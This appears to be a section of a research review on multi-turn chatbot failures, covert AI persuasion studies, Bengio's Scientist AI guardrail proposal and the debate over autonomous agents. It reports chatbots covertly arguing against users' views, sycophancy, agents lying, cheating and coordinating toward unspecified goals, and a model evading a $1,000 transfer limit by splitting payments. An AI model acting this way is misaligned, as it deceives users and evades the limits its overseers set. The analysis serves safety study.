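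The models hadn't lost much of their ability. Their score in a very good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between very good and very bad runs on the same request more than doubled, to an average of about 50 points. Besides answering too early, models relied too heavily on their own wrong answers and neglected the middle of the conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame misunderstandings of what the user wants rather than a lack of ability, which fits these results fairly well.

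On four kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 91% with the bulleted list and 59% with the split request. Its average rose to 77% when the simulated user ended the split request by repeating everything in a final message. That message contained the same facts as the list, so the earlier conversation presumably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

Some of this comes from the model's own earlier replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations with each of those replies replaced by "Acknowledged". Average scores rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which closes roughly a seventh of the gap in scores between split and complete requests. Replacements as long as the original replies worked equally well, so the benefit didn't come simply from shortening the text. But the effect varied by task. Scores for writing tool commands rose by 0.22, while those for writing code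 fell by 0.13, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a fall of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, with the biggest improvement in Python programming. In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a similar pattern. These are the scores of two of their eight models:

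| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, split | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Writing tool commands | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

On the split version of the database test, five of the eight models, including some much smaller ones, scored 42% or 43%, so something about the test may be limiting their scores. The results for code are more encouraging and suggest that developers can train models to handle this kind of conversation.

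Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it, for example by suggesting two bags of something instead of four and then deciding to keep four. This lowered accuracy on split requests from 55% to 47%, even though the final request was the same. Accuracy fell almost as much, from 92% to 84%, when the whole exchange was in a single message. Reading about an option that no longer applies is therefore enough to cause this mistake, even without repetition.

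All these experiments used simulated users and artificial splits. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions instead, and GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the second. Nobody asked the follow-up questions separately, so they may have been harder in themselves. Laban suspects that real users are also more difficult than simulated ones because they change their minds.

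### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's views by arguing for a position week after week. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

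| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

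Such conversations can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, and the models were persuasive in both directions. Later corrections reversed the harm, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

But in these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and the participants agreed to discuss it. At home, people mostly ask chatbots about other things, and they can change the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in persuasion studies has carried over to the real world.

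The covert chatbot result shows that repeating a loop doesn't necessarily build up an effect, but it doesn't show that repetition is harmless. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so some participants may have heard very little of its argument. It also argued against their existing views, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports its users' views and probably meets less resistance.

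An average can also hide rare cases. If long chats seriously harmed one user in 100,000, an experiment with 3,160 people would most likely include no one harmed this way, but there would be 5,000 such people among 500 million weekly users.

### What the user still provides

A chatbot without tools can still flatter someone, strengthen a delusion, give dangerous advice or change a vote. Some of this harm happens as the person reads, and neither an approval prompt nor a sandbox would prevent it. But damage outside the conversation usually requires the user to act.

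That wait gives people time to reconsider. If GPT-4o encouraged someone on a Saturday to send their boss a furious resignation letter, they could reread it on Monday and delete it. An agent with access to their email might already have sent it. OpenAI adds a little more delay by having ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions.

Users also provide judgement. Many of the ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) noticed the flattery and found it more irritating than harmful. One wanted to tell the model, "Just answer the damn question directly." But a user with anxiety described asking for illness statistics and getting them without question, which kept the worry going. A person is a weak check on a chatbot that has agreed with them for months, because it may have damaged their judgement.

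Chatbot users can also decide not to act on an answer, or start again. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to summarise the user's requests and taking that summary to a new chat. This leaves most of the model's earlier mistakes behind, although the user should check that the summary hasn't kept any. Starting a new chat with an agent also clears the earlier text, but it doesn't restore a file the agent deleted or recall an email it sent.

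## Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic AI

A chatbot without tools can still flatter its users, because it learns to do so in training. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to change the training as well. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research or to check an agent's planned actions.

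*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal for a non-agentic AI. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

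Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through the probabilities it gives. Karnofsky's tools also left action to people, but he expected ordinary software development to produce them. Bengio thinks current training tends to produce hidden goals, so most of his proposal is about training.

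### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is right. Ideally it averages over every theory that fits the data:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and is short. Each extra bit in its description halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work against theories that contain a hidden agenda, since describing the agenda takes extra bits.

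Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder. There is a 90% chance that the folder holds spare copies, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. There is a 10% chance that it holds the only copies, and then the chance of harm is 50%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

A system that adopted the more likely theory would report 0.1%. Avoiding this is the design's main safety advantage, because many accidents with agents come from treating a plausible assumption as certain.

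No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average over them. The network keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a plan over time.

### Training without imitation or rewards

Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that agents in recent incidents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. He and his colleagues trace such goals to two kinds of training. A model that learns to predict human text also learns to imitate people, including people who lie or want power. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever gets results or approval.

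Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text, but its data would separate what people claim from what is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Flat Earth Society page that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training record states only that the society made this claim in 2025. The system then has to explain why somebody would write it, for example because the claim is true or because the writer is mistaken. Measurements, the results of computer programs and proved theorems go into the data as facts.

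The other change is a rule that the researchers call consequence invariance. Training may reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people read its answers. The rule also limits how developers choose between versions. Suppose they release two versions that forecast bank failures and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often. That version may have scored better because its warnings frightened customers into withdrawing their money. The developers would then be selecting for influence without meaning to. Under the rule, they can add the bank failures to the data for a later system, but can't use them to choose between the current versions.

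The full design starts from an untrained network, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails. This is much easier, but part of the safety argument no longer applies.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the main result as a mathematical argument that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The theorem itself is short:

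chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Comparing predictors with similar errors matters because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them anyway.

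Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Scientist AI would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction to let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

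The researchers call this number illustrative, and it depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A predictor that generally underestimates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had that weakness, R would be about 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their bound weakens if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which a predictor can easily vary.

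They argue that C is small because training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how small C is. Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they couldn't prove that it is small enough.

### Checking an agent's next action

The guardrail is the part of the plan that could be useful soonest, since it works with agents that other companies have built. Imagine an agent that maintains a hospital's booking system:

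1. The agent proposes to install a software patch.
2. The world model generates plausible interpretations of the hospital's safety rules, and theories about what the patch will do.
3. The inference machine estimates the probability that installing it would cause harm.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, separate software blocks the patch and falls back on a safer option, such as asking an engineer.

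In step 2, considering several interpretations helps with vague instructions such as "clean up old branches", whose meaning can't be settled by permissions alone. A guardrail can block a deletion that would be harmful under a plausible reading of the request.

Blocking an action can also do harm. If the patch has a 0.3% chance of causing a breakdown but the old software has a 2% chance, a fixed limit of 0.1% would block the safer choice. The 2026 version therefore compares the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. It compares them in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an increase from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as an increase from 1% to 2%. The analysis still assumes that holding back is the cautious choice, and the researchers say other cases need separate treatment.

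### Why longer runs need a lower threshold

Small risks add up over many actions, so a limit that looks strict for one action can be very loose for a whole run. If every action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The last column below gives the limit per action that would keep the risk for the whole run at 1%.

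| Actions in the run | Risk if every action has a 0.1% chance of harm | Limit per action for a 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.0002% |

The 63% figure is a worst case because it assumes that every action carries the maximum allowed risk. If 990 of the 1,000 actions had a one-in-a-million risk and only ten had a risk of 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%. A guardrail could therefore cap the total risk for the whole run, add up the estimated risk of each action, and call a person when the sum reaches the cap. Bengio and colleagues mention this option but leave the details for future work.

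Very low limits are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that actions rated at a 0.001% risk of harm cause harm no more often than that, a developer would need to observe about 300,000 such actions and see no harm.

Adding up separate risks can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, a model got around a $1,000 limit by sending $1,000 twice. A guardrail that checked only the next transfer might approve both, so guardrails need to check earlier actions too. Bengio and colleagues accept that safe individual decisions don't guarantee a safe run, and treat the safety of the whole run as a separate condition that developers must check.

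### Turning the predictor into an agent

The most obvious objection is that anyone can put a question-answerer in a loop. A program could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility and reply that another copy of Scientist AI could check the questions and answers for danger, and that laws would be needed to deal with people who remove the check.

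LawZero now plans to build agents in roughly this way. The predictor would have no goals, and ordinary code that people can inspect would search and use tools. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in a neural network, but it doesn't make the agent honest. Suppose a user asks which email is most likely to persuade an investor to pay. If an email with a false sales figure would work best, an honest predictor will give that email the highest probability of success. The agent will send it unless the guardrail counts fraud as harm and recognises the email as fraudulent. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

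### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor can influence events even if it never takes an action. If it forecasts that a bank has a 5% chance of failing, customers stay calm and the forecast may be right. A forecast of 90% may also be right, because it would make customers panic. Since both forecasts can be accurate once people have read them, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give.

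The 2025 version of the proposal asks the system to predict what would happen in an imaginary world where nobody sees its answer. This removes the incentive to steer people, but the forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do see the answer. In the 2026 version, the system can also predict the effects of publishing each possible answer. If several answers would come true once published, the surrounding code chooses between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the one with the least expected harm. Somebody still has to decide which outcome is better, but other people can read the rule and object to it.

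### Unfamiliar situations and persistent agents

Estimates are most likely to fail in situations unlike the training data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system that averages over theories should become less certain in those situations, and that the guardrail should then block more actions. This works only if the right theory is among those the system averages over. They compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because the system may miss one. Their safety theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

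An agent may also get a harmful action past the guardrail by proposing many different ones, just as repeated attempts help attackers with prompt injection. Stopping the run after a few blocked actions would help. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so LawZero would have to keep up with the leading AI companies.

### What experiments show so far

Researchers have begun to test guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, but these use ordinary language models. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on office-style digital work and simulated household tasks. By default, a copy of the agent's own model predicted what each proposed action would lead to. In one version, the agent could use or ignore the prediction. In another, the guardrail blocked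 actions it predicted to be unsafe, and the agent had to revise them.

| Model | Digital work: safety score without prediction | Digital work: safety score with blocking | Household tasks done safely without prediction | Household tasks done safely with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
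| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Blocking improved the safety scores of all four models for digital work, which is more encouraging than the paper's title. It helped only Gemini with the household tasks. When the agents could ignore the predictions, the safety scores for digital work fell for two models and rose for the other two.

Blocking also used about 6.3 times as many tokens on digital work and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Completion scores on digital work fell by about 8 points for GLM and 5 for Terra, and barely changed for Gemini.

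The predictions became less reliable further into the future, which is a problem for a guardrail meant to prevent delayed harm. Overall accuracy could hide this because most actions are safe. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

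These experiments are relevant to LawZero's short-term plan, but they don't test the full design. Bengio wants to replace the kind of language model that imitates people and then estimates risks. LawZero has also published an experiment in which language models detected changes that researchers had made to their internal activations, but that experiment doesn't test Scientist AI either.

Most of the proposal therefore remains untested. Bengio and colleagues have specified what converting ordinary text into labelled claims must achieve, but have no finished method for doing it. In the 2025 paper, they noted that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with theories much shorter than a general world model would need. Neither of their papers tests a complete Scientist AI, so there is no evidence yet that it would be as capable as current models or that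 its risk estimates would be reliable enough to control an agent.

### Whether competitors would wait

A company that adopted the full design would have to train a new kind of system from scratch while its rivals kept improving their agents. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to favour more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution and hope a safer way to get the benefits of AI would make an agreement easier.

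The guardrail has better prospects because a company could add it to an agent it already sells. But a check that multiplies the computing bill by six gives the company a reason to skip it. Gwern Branwen made a similar argument about human review. Reducing the computing needed for each prediction would help, and so would checking only actions that are hard to undo. A legal requirement would help more because it would also apply to competitors.

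### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face take a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs its own code without fixed limits. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step, and they see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks.

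One example Mitchell and colleagues give is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People compared the report with other warning systems and found that it was wrong. The researchers want people to keep meaningful control, and they support agents with limited autonomy.

The top level is harder to define than the paper's title suggests. Coding agents already write and run new programs, usually in a sandbox and sometimes for hours without approval. If the sandbox counts as a fixed limit, these agents are acceptable in principle, and what matters is whether the limit holds. If it doesn't count, the proposal would rule out products that many programmers use every day.

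Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people can control AI without a drastic measure or a technical breakthrough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Companies can limit that power with existing engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and least privilege, while regulators and courts deal with the remaining harm.

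They also doubt that an agent that badly misunderstood its goal would be given important tasks. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something more important. On this view, agents get wider powers only after they have worked reliably with narrow ones.

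Both positions accept agents with limited powers and human oversight. They differ on whether society should rule out full autonomy in advance or let companies extend autonomy as their controls improve. The Hugging Face break-in supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the engineering, because a properly sealed network would have prevented it. It also weakens the assumption that companies will use the controls they have, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the attack and staff let the test continue.

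Scientist AI could be useful under either approach. *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as one safeguard alongside independent verification and operational controls. This seems the best use for it while so much remains untested. If a guardrail wrongly rates an email deletion as safe, an agent with read-only access still can't delete the email.
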